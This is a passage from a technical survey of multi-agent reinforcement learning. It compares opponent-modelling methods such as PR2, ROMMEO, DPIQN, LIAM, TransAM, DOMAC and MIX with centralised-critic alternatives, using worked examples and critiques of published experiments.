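For continuous actions, $\rho$ is a network that turns random noise, the state and the ego agent's action into a sampled response. It is trained with Stein variational gradient descent, which moves samples towards responses to which the critic assigns high values, while a second term pushes the samples apart so that they do not all converge on the same response.

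PR2-AC needs the state, everyone's past actions and the ego agent's own reward, but not the other agents' policies. Wen and colleagues show that an exact gradient would weight each sampled response by its true probability divided by its probability under $\rho$. These weights require the true response policy, so PR2-AC leaves them out, and the accuracy of its gradient depends on how closely $\rho$ matches that policy.

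### ROMMEO: an optimistic model with a penalty

Tian, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective*, also let the ego agent predict a better partner than the one it has seen, but penalise it for straying too far from the evidence. Their method, ROMMEO, reverses PR2's order. The ego agent first predicts the others' actions with a model $\rho(a_{-i} \mid s)$, then chooses its own action with a policy $\pi(a_i \mid s, a_{-i})$ that takes the prediction as input. At each step it maximises

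$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a_i, a_{-i}) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s, a_{-i}))\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the others' past actions in that state.

The reward term affects the model as well as the policy, pulling $\rho$ towards partner actions that would lead to high reward given how the ego agent would reply. The entropy term keeps the ego agent's replies varied so that it continues to explore. Without the KL penalty, as Tian, Wen and colleagues explain, the model could converge to an ideal partner that does not exist. The real partner cannot see the ego agent's policy and may be learning something different.

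With $\alpha = 1$, the best model has a simple form:

$$\rho(a_{-i} \mid s) \propto P(a_{-i} \mid s) \sum_{a_i} \exp Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

For the climbing game, treated as a single step, the sums are about 59,875 for a partner that plays A, 1,098 for B and 553 for C. If the partner has played all three equally often so far, the model gives A a probability of 0.97. This raises the expected reward to 10.9, from 7.9 for a model that matched the partner's past play, with a penalty of only 0.96. If the partner had played A just 1% of the time and split the rest evenly, the model would still give A a probability of 0.42.

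The penalty is therefore weak in this game, and its strength depends on the scale of the rewards. If every payoff were a tenth as large, the model of the partner who picks evenly would give A a probability of only 0.35, close to the observed frequency of one third. The weight $\alpha$ applies only to the entropy term, so a developer who wants a more or less optimistic model has to rescale the rewards or add a separate weight to the penalty.

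Tian, Wen and colleagues give two algorithms. ROMMEO-Q keeps a table of values and estimates $P$ by counting the partner's past actions. ROMMEO-AC, for continuous actions, uses a separate network for each part. One fits $P$ to the recorded actions, much as an ordinary inferring policy would, and another learns $\rho$ from the critic and $P$. Tian, Kladny and colleagues, who developed TDOM, describe ROMMEO as combining the opponent models of MADDPG and PR2. Because $P$ comes from the replay buffer, it can fall behind a partner that is learning quickly.

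The optimistic model also supplies the next actions for the critic target. Against the partner that picks each action with equal probability, ROMMEO's estimated value for a round of the climbing game is about 9.9 after the penalty, although the ego agent can earn at most 1.7 on average against that partner.

### Results in the climbing game

Tian, Wen and colleagues compared ROMMEO-Q with four other methods, including PR2 and Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learner, over 100 episodes of the climbing game. ROMMEO-Q reached A with A significantly more often than the baselines, though they plot the results as curves without stating the probabilities. The difference in reward between ROMMEO-Q and the strongest baseline looks small because the worse equilibrium gives a reward of 7 and the best one 11. Their printed payoff table gives the second agent 3 for C with C, presumably a misprint, since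 the agents share every reward.

They also tested a version that replaced the learned model with the partner's observed frequencies, the comparison most relevant to inferring policies. Early in one run that they examined closely, penalties for mismatches made the probability of A drop sharply in both the policies and the models. Later, each agent's model predicted a higher probability of A before the partner actually became more likely to play it. The ego agent responded to this prediction by playing A, which made A a better choice for the partner, and the prediction came true.

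### Results in the Max of Two Quadratic game

Both papers also use a continuous game in which two agents each choose a number between −10 and 10 and share the reward

$$\max\left\{-0.8\left[\left(\tfrac{a_1+5}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{a_2+5}{3}\right)^2\right],\; 10 - (a_1-5)^2 - (a_2-5)^2\right\}.$$

The reward has a broad peak of 0 at $(-5, -5)$ and a narrow peak of 10 at $(5, 5)$. Agents that start at $(0, 0)$ receive −4.4. If they move together towards the higher peak, the reward first falls to about −8.6, near $(1.95, 1.95)$.

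An accurate model of the partner doesn't help here either. If the partner stays at 0, the ego agent's best response is −5, which earns −2.2, while moving to 5 would earn −11.1. Moving to 5 becomes the best response only when the partner has moved beyond about 1.3.

Wen and colleagues tested ordinary opponent modelling with a baseline that added a model of the opponent to DDPG. They trained the model by supervised learning on the opponent's most recent behaviour and fed its predictions to the critic. This baseline ended at the lower peak, as did MADDPG and independent DDPG. A method based on soft Q-learning occasionally found the higher peak, and PR2-AC reached it after exploring widely at the start of training.

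Tian, Wen and colleagues ran the game for 200 episodes of 25 steps with a similar set of baselines. ROMMEO-AC found the higher peak, while most of the baselines reached only the lower one. PR2-AC also found the higher peak but took many more steps. As in the climbing game, ROMMEO's models of the partner moved towards the best action before the policies did.

These results support the claim that agents can get stuck even when their supervised models are accurate. They are weaker evidence for the proposed fixes, because exploration also matters in this game. ROMMEO-AC uses a stochastic policy throughout training, whereas MADDPG and the supervised baseline have deterministic actors and depend on added noise. Tian, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the deterministic methods need careful tuning of that noise or a separate exploration stage. Tian, Kladny and colleagues later found that ROMMEO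 failed in this game on some random seeds. When they gave PR2 a stochastic policy and an entropy bonus, it converged faster than the original, but its learning fluctuated a lot.

### Optimism about a rival

Predicting that the other agent will act in the ego agent's interest makes sense when the two share a reward, but it can be badly wrong when they are rivals.

Suppose a predator can guard a doorway, which earns 3 if the prey comes through it and 0 otherwise, or give chase, which earns 1 either way. The prey has used the doorway 10% of the time, so guarding is worth 0.3 and the predator should chase. PR2's formula predicts that the prey will use the guarded doorway with probability 0.95, which makes guarding worth about 2.9. ROMMEO's formula lowers that probability to 0.41 because it takes the 10% record into account, but guarding is still worth more than chasing, at 1.2. The prey has an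 incentive to avoid the guarded doorway, unlike the partner in the climbing game, who gains by making the optimistic prediction come true.

Wen and colleagues tested PR2-AC on four tasks from the MADDPG paper. It did best in cooperative navigation, without access to the other agents' policies. In the three competitive tasks it beat every baseline except MADDPG, and it did especially badly in physical deception. Wen and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to its critic, which had access to PR2-AC's exact policies during training, while PR2-AC had no access to its rivals' policies. An over-optimistic model of the adversary could also explain PR2-AC's weaker results, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

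In Tian, Kladny and colleagues' predator–prey tournament, ROMMEO's predators did worst against each of the three kinds of prey, and PR2's prey did worst against each of the three kinds of predators. The doorway problem may explain why ROMMEO's predators did badly, since each predator's model predicts the prey as well as its teammates, and the reward term biases both predictions towards actions that suit the predator. TDOM avoids this because it predicts each opponent with that opponent's own critic.

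### What the convergence proofs cover

Both papers prove that their value updates converge to a single set of estimates. Each update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of value estimates by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a hundred exact updates reduce an initial error to about 0.6% of its size or less.

The proofs apply to few games. PR2's proof requires a symmetric game with only one equilibrium, which rules out both the climbing game and the Max of Two Quadratic game, since each has two. Wen and colleagues tested a two-action game whose only equilibrium is for both agents to choose each action half the time. Plain gradient learners circled the equilibrium, while PR2 reached it. ROMMEO's proof allows several equilibria but requires a symmetric game with a single best outcome. The climbing game has a single best outcome but is not symmetric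 in the usual sense, because B against C yields 6 and C against B yields 0. The proofs also assume exact updates, so they don't cover networks that learn from samples.

A more basic limit is that ROMMEO's guarantee applies only to its own objective. Tian, Wen and colleagues state that their theorems do not guarantee the best outcome in the game, which also depends on how the opponent learns. An ego agent could maximise the ROMMEO objective exactly, play A almost every time, and still earn about −6.3 against a partner that always picks evenly among its actions.

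### Partners that learn in other ways

In most of these experiments, all the agents learned with the same algorithm, which is called self-play. Self-play favours optimistic methods because each agent that expects its partner to play better is paired with one that expects the same. For example, if two ROMMEO agents each expect the other to play A, both will play A.

Wen and colleagues also paired PR2-AC with each of four other algorithms in the Max of Two Quadratic game. The pair reached the lower peak when the partner was MADDPG or DDPG plus a supervised opponent model, and failed to converge to either peak when it was independent DDPG or the soft Q-learning method. No mixed pair reached the higher peak, which had been PR2-AC's main advantage. Tian, Wen and colleagues leave such pairings to future work. Wei and Luke describe a similar result from earlier research on lenient learners, which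 easily reached the best equilibrium with copies of themselves but had difficulty with partners that used entirely different algorithms.

Agents that do not model their partners face the same difficulty. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) studies how well agents cooperate with partners they did not meet in training, starting with a simple two-player grid game. It trains agents by self-play across a large range of environments. Its results suggest that varying the environments may prepare agents for new partners much better than varying the training partners. This approach might also make PR2 or ROMMEO agents less dependent on a partner that learns as they do, but that would need a separate test, because the paper's self-play agents learn independently and have no model of their partner.

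## Modelling others from one's own observations

The policy models described so far take the other agent's observation as input, which the ego agent usually cannot get after training. MADDPG avoids this problem by discarding the models and the critic when training ends. But an agent that needs predictions while it acts must compute them from its own observations. Some agents never get the others' observations or actions, even in training.

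### Predictions for the critic and for the actor

A model inside the critic improves the critic target and so affects the ego agent's behaviour only through what the actor learns, whereas a model that feeds the actor directly affects every choice of action. The actor gains most from such a model when it may meet several kinds of opponent and has to work out which one it is facing.

In the earlier example, the joint manoeuvre earns 10 if the partner picks action 1, and the solo move always earns 7.5. Suppose half of all partners pick action 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.2. At the start of an episode, the predicted probability of action 1 is 0.55, so the ego agent should choose the solo move. If it then sees the partner pick action 1 once, the probability that the partner is the 0.9 type rises to $0.9/(0.9+0.2) \approx 0.82$, and the predicted probability of action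 1 at the next step rises to 0.77. The manoeuvre's expected reward is then 7.7, and it rises to 8.7 after a second such observation. An agent that knew the partner's type would average 8.25 per step, against 7.5 for an agent that could never infer it.

The actor does not strictly need a model for this. The prediction is a function of the agent's own observations and actions, so an actor with a memory of the episode could compute it. The model provides a better training signal. An actor trained on reward alone must learn from delayed and noisy returns that the partner's last move is worth remembering, while a model is trained on a label at every step. An experiment that compares a model with memory against an actor without memory therefore measures the combined effect of memory and prediction.

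### Predicting actions as an extra training task

The simplest design adds a prediction loss to an ordinary actor-critic loss. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{actor-critic}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lambda_j \mathcal{L}_j ,$$

where $K$ is the number of other agents, $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the cross-entropy between the predicted and observed actions of agent $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is a weight. The labels are the others' actions, which the agent needs only in training. The base algorithm is A3C, an actor-critic method that learns from fresh experience gathered by many parallel workers and has no replay buffer.

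In AMS-A3C, the version with fully shared layers, the actor never receives the prediction, so predicting can help only by improving the shared features. In AMF-A3C, the upper layers split into two branches, one for the other agent's policy and one for the ego agent's decisions. The network multiplies the two branches' features element by element before computing the actor's and critic's outputs, so the actor uses what the prediction branch has learned.

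The choice of weight mattered more with a teammate that strongly favoured a fixed path, where a constant weight of 0.1 or a weight that quickly decayed from 1 worked best. With a teammate that wandered, all the weights did about equally well. In the object-carrying task, over ten runs, AMS-A3C became significantly better than plain A3C after 60,000 episodes with the wandering teammate and after 90,000 with the fixed-path teammate. Plain A3C's reward fell late in training with the wandering teammate, while AMS-A3C and AMF-A3C kept improving. In the two-player version of Pommerman, a game of placing bombs, the advantage over plain A3C became significant after 3.5 million episodes for AMS-A3C and 5.5 million for AMF-A3C.

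AMF-A3C takes its multiplied features from DPIQN, which Hong, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems*, built on a deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN has no separate actor. It estimates the value of each action and takes the best one. DPIQN's loss is $\lambda\mathcal{L}_Q + \mathcal{L}_{PI}$, where $\mathcal{L}_Q$ is the usual value loss, $\mathcal{L}_{PI}$ is the prediction loss, and

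$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{PI}}} .$$

With five actions, an untrained model has a prediction loss of about 1.61, so $\lambda$ starts near 0.8. If the loss falls to 0.1, $\lambda$ rises to about 3.2. Training therefore emphasizes modelling the other agent at first and learning the network's own values later. Randomness in the other agent's policy limits this rise. If that policy has an entropy of 0.80, like the speaker's in the earlier example, $\lambda$ reaches only about 1.1 even with a perfect model.

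Hong and colleagues tested DPIQN and a recurrent version, DRPIQN, in a grid-world football game, with images of the whole field as input. Rewards run from $-1$ for a loss to 1 for a win. Against one scripted opponent that attacked or defended at random from episode to episode, DQN averaged $-0.063$ and both new versions 0.999. With a scripted teammate and two opponents, DQN averaged $-0.152$, and the new versions' scores depended on whom they modelled:

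| Agents modelled | DPIQN | DRPIQN |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate and opponents | 0.761 | 0.695 |
| Opponents only | 0.645 | 0.714 |
| Teammate only | 0.233 | 0.854 |

Modelling only the teammate gave the worst result for one version and the best for the other. Hong and colleagues average over 100,000 test episodes but don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the pattern may be due to chance in training.

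In an ablation on the one-opponent game, versions of DPIQN without the prediction loss or the adaptive weight reached the same final training reward as the full version, about 0.8, but took longer to get there. Much of the large gap to DQN therefore probably comes from the extra branch of the network rather than from the prediction loss.

### Reconstructing what the others see and do

The designs so far suit games in which the agent can see the whole board. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address the harder case with LIAM, short for local information agent modelling. At each step it works as follows:

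1. A recurrent encoder takes the ego agent's observations and past actions in this episode and compresses them into a vector $z_t$.
2. In training only, a decoder tries to reconstruct the others' current observations and actions from $z_t$.
3. The actor and critic both receive $z_t$ alongside the ego agent's current observation.

The encoder and decoder minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big\lVert \hat o_{-i}(z_t) - o_{-i,t}\big\rVert^2 - \log \hat\pi_{-i}(a_{-i,t}\mid z_t)\Big],$$

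where $T$ is the length of the episode, $\hat o_{-i}$ is the reconstructed observation and $\hat\pi_{-i}$ the predicted action distribution. The second term is the familiar action loss. The reinforcement learning loss does not change the encoder, so $z_t$ can't drift away from describing the others.

Reconstructing observations is useful in double speaker–listener, one of the test tasks, where two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour but can see only the other's colour. An agent can infer its own colour by reconstructing its partner's observation from the messages it has received. Where the evidence is ambiguous, squared error pulls the reconstruction towards an average. This average is useful for a colour coded as three binary values, because it gives a probability for each value, but for a position it can be a place where the other agent never goes. A single Gaussian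 has the same weakness.

The other tasks were level-based foraging, where two agents collect food that sometimes takes both of them to collect, and a pursuit game in which three predators chase the ego agent. In each task, the other agents used policies from a fixed set of ten. Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with a recurrent policy that had no model of the other agents, and with a model that could also see the others' observations and actions at run time. The policy without a model also had memory, so comparing it with LIAM isolates the value of the reconstruction. LIAM generally earned higher returns than that policy, and in some cases about as much as the model with full access.

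*TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) replaces the recurrent encoder with a transformer, a network that weighs all the steps in a window against one another. Its inputs are the ego agent's rewards, actions and observations, each as a separate token, and its labels are again the others' observations and actions. Over five seeds in each of four tasks (pursuit, cooperative navigation, level-based foraging and Overcooked, a cooking game for two), TransAM matched or exceeded a baseline that received the others' true observations and actions. LIAM did about as well. Extra information cannot make the best possible policy worse, so any advantage over that baseline must come from how the agents trained.

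The same experiments loosen the link between accuracy and return. A rival method that used a different loss, PEL, predicted the others' actions as well as TransAM or better in three of the four tasks, but earned the lowest returns in most of them. LIAM predicted actions less accurately than PEL and still earned much more. An ablation in cooperative navigation points the same way:

| Version of TransAM | Return | Action accuracy |
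|---|---|---|
| Full | −48.76 | 85.7% |
| One token per step | −48.94 | 78.7% |
| Average of all embeddings | −49.37 | 61.7% |
| Reconstructs actions only | −49.93 | 72.1% |

Accuracy in predicting actions varies by 24 percentage points across the versions, and return varies by about 2%. The version that reconstructs only actions has the lowest return, even though another version predicts actions less accurately. This supports including the other agents' observations among the labels. But the differences in return are small, and Wallace and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison.

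### Models without any opponent data

Even in training, the opponents' data may be out of reach, for instance when a third party supplies the opponent. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models*, train models with no labels at all. In their method, DOMAC, agent $i$ has a model $\mu_k$ for each opponent $k$, which turns the agent's own observation into probabilities for that opponent's actions. The agent's policy takes a guessed set of opponent actions $\hat a$ as input, and its final action probabilities are an average over the guesses:

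$$\rho(a_i \mid o_i) = \sum_{\hat a} \pi(a_i \mid o_i, \hat a)\prod_k \mu_k(\hat a_k \mid o_i) .$$

The gradient of the agent's own return then updates both $\pi$ and the models. If the agent makes better decisions when a model guesses "left" more often, training raises the probability that the model assigns to "left". The critic takes as input only the observations and actions of the agent's own team, and it estimates five quantiles of the return distribution instead of its average.

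Three opponents with six actions each have 216 joint actions, so DOMAC samples some of them. In Pommerman, 80 samples did about as well as 180, but the larger sample raised inference time from 9.3 to 42.1 seconds.

Sun and colleagues tested DOMAC on eight tasks in pursuit games, Pommerman and StarCraft, all against static opponents. They measured speed as the share of the training run that a method needed to match the best result of a baseline without opponent models. With five predators chasing two prey, the baseline needed 77.1% of the run, DOMAC needed 30.2%, and a version that used the opponents' true policies needed 16.9%. Adding only the new critic to the baseline reduced the share to 42.4%, and adding only the opponent models reduced it to 45.2%. The critic alone was faster than the opponent models alone in six of the eight tasks.

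It is less clear whether these models predict opponents, because the return doesn't determine what each output means. Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and the policy dodges right when the guess is "left". If the labels "left" and "right" are swapped in both the model and the policy, the agent behaves exactly as before and earns the same return. Sun and colleagues report that the KL divergence from the opponents' true policies fell during training, and that models with five outputs, one per opponent action, beat models with 3, 8 or 16. They also found that hiding the opponents from the agent's observations lowered performance, but that would hurt almost any policy. The training objective does not explain the falling divergence, so anyone who wants to use the outputs as predictions, for example in a critic target, should first check them against real actions. If no real actions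 are available, it is safer to treat the outputs as internal features of the policy.

### Choosing what to predict

Actions may not be the best thing to predict. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train four recurrent encoders on the ego agent's own observations and actions. One learns to predict the opponents' actions, one their current observations, one the joint state a step or two ahead, and one the ego agent's own total reward over the next 2 to 10 steps. Their method, MIX, combines the four embeddings $e^k$ into one input for the actor:

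$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w^k \odot e^k ,$$

where $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication and the weights $w^k$ for each feature sum to 1 across the encoders. The policy's own loss trains the weights, but each encoder learns only from its prediction loss.

An embedding trained to predict the agent's own reward can ignore differences between opponent moves that lead to the same outcome. Unlike the other three, this objective also needs no data about the opponents. A contrastive loss trains the encoder to identify which of the reward totals in the batch followed. This worked noticeably better than predicting the total directly.

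Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues support the idea with a proof that more information about future rewards in the embedding lowers an upper bound on the uncertainty of the return. The bound is weaker support than it sounds because it counts all the information in the embedding, including what the agent's current observation already contains. An embedding that merely copied the observation would lower the bound without helping the actor.

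The experiments are more persuasive. The tasks were Kuhn poker (a three-card game), pursuit with the ego agent as prey, level-based foraging, and simulated football against six built-in players. All methods used PPO, another actor-critic algorithm that trains on fresh data, with 5 to 20 seeds. When the actor received only one of the four embeddings, the best choice depended on the task. Future reward was best in pursuit and foraging but poor in poker, where the opponent's observation, which includes the hidden card, did best. Predicted actions generally did poorly but were highly competitive in football. Each single embedding did badly in at least one task, while MIX matched or beat the best single embedding in three tasks and came slightly behind it in poker.

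LIAM did worse in these tests than in Wallace and colleagues'. It matched MIX in poker but struggled in pursuit and foraging, where Wallace and colleagues had found it about as good as TransAM. The two studies used different base algorithms and different sets of opponents, and Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained some of their opponents to behave as differently from one another as possible. A ranking of such methods from one study is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank in another setting.

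They also tested whether the predictions help simply by serving as an extra training task. Plain PPO with all four predictions as additional outputs did better than PPO without them when the prey had a limited view, but not when it could see everything. MIX did better still in both cases. In the pursuit game, MIX took 5.18 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.83 without a model and 2.73 for LIAM. Training took 4.32 hours, compared with 3.18 and 3.43 hours respectively.

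### Foraging under fog

None of these comparisons shows whether a trained agent still uses its predictions when it acts, which Petran and Edelkamp tested directly. In their experiment, two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid. Each agent sees only the cells within a radius of 2 (thick fog) or 5 (thin fog) and cannot see through walls. An agent earns 1 point for reaching a food item, or half a point if both arrive together. The sparse map has seven items behind walls and the dense map has five near the centre, so equally good players would average 3.5 points on the sparse map and 2.5 on the dense one.

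The opponent model predicts where the opponent is going. A transformer takes the learner's last 50 observations and the changes between them, and outputs a heatmap of the grid with a probability for each cell. After an episode, the program finds the food that the opponent reached next and labels the preceding steps with that cell, slightly blurred. If the opponent never reached any more food, the program uses the opponent's final position as the label. The heatmap is an extra input layer for a value-based learner, a variant of DQN. The baseline is the same learner without the heatmap.

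Both learners trained for 30,000 episodes against a greedy forager, which heads for the nearest food unless it estimates that the learner is closer. The tests added a forager not used in training that picks its food at random, and a tracker that sees everything and tries to take the food nearest the learner. Each setting used three seeds, with 1,000 test episodes per seed.

The other important setting was the length of the target. A one-step target, like the one MADDPG's critic uses, combines one real reward with the network's own estimate of what follows, while a three-step target uses three real rewards before the estimate. With one-step targets the baseline was unstable. On the sparse map, one of its runs collapsed in thick fog, and all three runs in thin fog ended at 37–46% of an equal share. No run with the opponent model collapsed. With three-step targets on the sparse map, both learners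 trained properly, and against the greedy forager the one with the model earned 95–99.9% of an equal share, compared with 77–88% for the baseline.

### The blindfold test

Petran and Edelkamp then set the heatmap to zero after training and replayed the tests. The advantage is the learner's score minus the baseline's.

| Map and fog | Target | Opponent | Score, then blindfolded | Advantage, then blindfolded |
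|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, thick | Three-step | Greedy | 3.33 → 2.23 | +0.64 → −0.47 |
| Sparse, thick | Three-step | Random | 2.77 → 2.10 | +0.31 → −0.37 |
| Sparse, thin | Three-step | Greedy | 3.50 → 3.02 | +0.41 → −0.07 |
| Sparse, thin | Three-step | Random | 2.81 → 2.57 | +0.52 → +0.28 |
| Sparse, thin | One-step | Greedy | 3.17 → 2.50 | +1.50 → +0.84 |
| Sparse, thick | One-step | Tracker | 2.10 → 2.10 | +0.52 → +0.52 |
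| Dense, thick | One-step | Greedy | 2.18 → 2.13 | +0.57 → +0.53 |

Where both learners trained well, the advantage depended on having the prediction at run time. Without the prediction, the advantage vanished in five of the six three-step settings on the sparse map. The loss against the greedy forager was larger in thick fog (1.10 points) than in thin fog (0.48), which is consistent with the learner relying on the heatmap for what it could not see.

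Where one-step training was unstable, much of the advantage remained after blinding. On the dense map in thick fog almost all of it remained, so the model had helped there by making training more stable. Results against the tracker support this. The tracker goes after food near the learner, and the learner already knows its own position, so the heatmap adds little. Against the tracker, the advantage over the baseline was close to zero in well-trained settings, but in unstable ones it was large and remained after blinding.

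The drop to −0.47 overstates the value of the heatmap's information. The heatmap's probabilities always summed to 1 in training, so the network was never trained on an all-zero heatmap, and some of the drop comes from the unfamiliar input. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge this. A fairer test would substitute the average heatmap, or one from a different episode, which would keep the input familiar while removing the information about this opponent.

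The experiments also used only three seeds. The +0.64 has a standard deviation of 0.20 across seeds, so it is probably real, but the +0.31 against the random forager has a standard deviation of 0.31 and may be noise. In the sparse, thick-fog settings with one-step targets, Petran and Edelkamp left the baseline's collapsed run out of the comparison, which makes the model's advantage there look smaller than it was.

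A more serious doubt is that the heatmap summarises 50 past observations that the baseline does not receive. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both learners an additional map of where the food and the opponent probably were, the advantage on the sparse map in thin fog shrank from +0.96 to +0.04. In thick fog it fell only from +0.90 to +0.60. A simple record of past sightings can replace the opponent model when visibility is good, so it makes sense to try that first when building such an agent.

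### What carries over to actor-critic learning

Petran and Edelkamp excluded policy-gradient learners on the grounds that these fail in different ways. The run-time benefit should still carry over to such learners, because it depends on what the agent can observe, not how it learned. MADDPG's actor also receives only its own observation, so a forecast of the opponent's destination would be as useful to it in a game with fog of war.

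The steadier training may carry over only partly to MADDPG. Its critic learns from one-step targets, the setting where the foraging baseline broke down. But the critic already receives every agent's observations, so a prediction from the ego agent's history would add little information, and any gain would have to come through the actor. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' results with A3C are evidence that the extra training task can steady an actor-critic learner without a centralised critic. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), on learning to defend computer networks, reports a similar effect. Removing the opponent model lowered performance by 16 points against an attacker that probes and withdraws and by 10 against another kind, and results varied more between seeds. Another component had already been removed, so these figures do not measure the opponent model's value in the complete system.

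LIAM, TransAM and MIX train on fresh data, so the embedding always comes from a recent encoder. MADDPG trains from a replay buffer, and if the buffer stored only the embedding, the actor would receive outputs of older encoders. The learner therefore has to store enough history to recompute the embedding, as Petran and Edelkamp do by storing the observation window with each step. The critic target also needs the embedding for the next step, because the ego agent's next action depends on it.

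### When the policy ignores the prediction

If the opponent model and the policy both start from random weights, the early predictions are noise, and the policy learns to ignore them almost entirely. In Petran and Edelkamp's preliminary runs, the learner rarely recovered from this even after the predictions had become good, so they first trained the opponent model on recorded games between scripted agents. DPIQN's adaptive weight serves a similar purpose by holding back value learning until the predictions improve. Petran and Edelkamp also use a full heatmap as input because the much larger features from the map easily outweigh a short summary vector.

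The sign of this fault is that the agent's actions hardly change when a tester swaps its predictions for those from another episode. The tester should check for this early in training, while there is time to restart, and repeat the check against opponents whose intentions are hidden. A well-functioning agent may also make little use of the predictions against the tracker or on a map full of food.

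### When the model knows only its training opponents

Most of these methods assume that opponents come from a fixed set. A model can then learn to recognise the members of that set without learning anything general about how opponents behave. Its log loss stays low on familiar opponents, but on new ones the loss jumps and the return falls. Hong and colleagues tested this with scripted players that kept to either attack or defence for a whole episode in training, but switched between the two every 4 to 10 steps in the test. Against a single opponent, DPIQN still averaged a return of 0.909. In the game with two players per team, the version that modelled only its teammate fell from 0.233 to 0.076 when the opponents switched.

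The only reliable way to test how a model handles unfamiliar opponents is to hold out whole opponents, not just episodes, from every stage of training. Petran and Edelkamp's random forager was new to the learner, but the opponent model had been pre-trained on recorded games with it, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles unfamiliar opponents. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues kept training and test opponents separate. All their methods did worse against unseen opponents, but MIX generally still did best.

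Opponents that keep learning are harder still to model. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) describes MLIAM, a version of LIAM in which all the agents learn and are of the same kind. Hong and colleagues paired DPIQN with a teammate that was itself learning by DQN. The pair averaged 0.829, compared with 0.529 for two DQN agents and 0.555 when DPIQN was replaced by a DQN with the replay "fingerprints" described earlier. The DPIQN agent ran forward to support its teammate's attacks, but the DQN teammate did not do the same.

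## Choosing between learned models and the alternatives

Independent learning, MAPPO, COMA and QMIX all train several agents together without modelling any agent's policy, and several of them have beaten MADDPG in benchmarks. Which of them a developer can use depends first on the information available to the learning algorithm during training.

### Four alternatives

In independent learning, each agent learns only from its own experience and needs nothing from the other agents. Independent Q-learning uses a replay buffer, so it has the stale-data problem that misled the listener's critic in the first example. Independent PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns on-policy, training only on experience from its current policy. It limits how far an update can move the policy, so it can take several gradient steps on each batch before discarding it. The other agents still change between batches,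 but the ego agent never trains on experience with much older versions of them.

MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) adds a centralised critic, which estimates the value $V(s)$ of a situation and takes no actions as input. In its simplest form, the critic target is

$$y = r + \gamma V(s').$$

MAPPO's target does not include any agent's next action. All the agents were following recent policies when they generated the data, so the average reward already reflects how the others behave. MAPPO therefore does not need the others' policies in training, though it does need global information. MAA2C is a simpler, related method that takes one gradient step per batch.

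COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradient) has a critic over joint actions, as MADDPG does. It uses this critic to estimate how much one agent's action contributed to the team's reward:

$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid o_i)\, Q(s, b, a_{-i}).$$

The sum is the agent's average value under its own policy, with the others' actions held fixed. In the earlier example, suppose the partner picked action 1, so the joint manoeuvre is worth 10 and the solo move 7.5. If the ego agent chooses each half the time, the average is 8.75, and the manoeuvre gets an advantage of 1.25. The calculation requires only the ego agent's policy and the actions the others took, which are recent because COMA learns on-policy.

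Like FACMAC, QMIX factorises the team's value, computing it from each agent's ratings of its own actions. VDN, an earlier method, just adds up the ratings. QMIX's design guarantees that the best joint action consists of each agent's top-rated action, so the critic target can use those actions without searching every combination. To find the top-rated actions, the learner must run every agent's rating network, which determines that agent's policy. QMIX therefore needs the others' policies, as well as a reward that the whole team shares.

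### Critics and models are separate choices

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) divides multi-agent learning systems into eight modules and lists the mode of training and execution separately from the modelling of other agents. A centralised critic belongs to the training mode because it determines what information the learner uses. An inferring policy is a model of another agent, and a method can use one with or without a centralised critic.

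Centralised critics and learned models of other agents can be used separately or together. Standard MADDPG and MAPPO have centralised critics but no learned models. The A3C agents of Hernandez-Leal and colleagues predicted other agents' actions but had no centralised critic. MADDPG with inferring policies has both, and independent PPO has neither. Maisonhaute and colleagues complain that papers usually present complete algorithms without making clear which part they change. For example, comparing MADDPG with independent DDPG tests the effect of centralising the critic, but not the effect of learning models.

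The table lists the methods available at three levels of access.

| What the learner can observe in training | Methods available | Use for an inferring policy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's policies, observations and actions | All four alternatives (QMIX only with a shared reward); MADDPG with true policies | Little, since the true policies are available |
| Everyone's observations and actions, but only the ego agent's policy | Independent learning; MAPPO or COMA for the ego agent alone; MADDPG with inferring policies; LIAM | Supplies the others' next actions when the ego agent learns from a replay buffer |
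| The ego agent's own observations, actions and rewards | Independent learning; models without opponent data, such as DOMAC | None, because there are no recorded actions to fit |

In a case between the last two rows, the ego agent sees the other agents' actions but not their observations. It can then fit a model that predicts their actions from its own history, as the decentralised version of LeMOL does.

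### MADDPG against independent DDPG

The best-known evidence for a centralised critic is Lowe and colleagues' speaker–listener experiment, in which agents trained with MADDPG reached 84.0% of targets, compared with 32.0% for independent DDPG. Four other independent methods ranged from 13.6% for a basic policy-gradient method to 24.8% for DQN.

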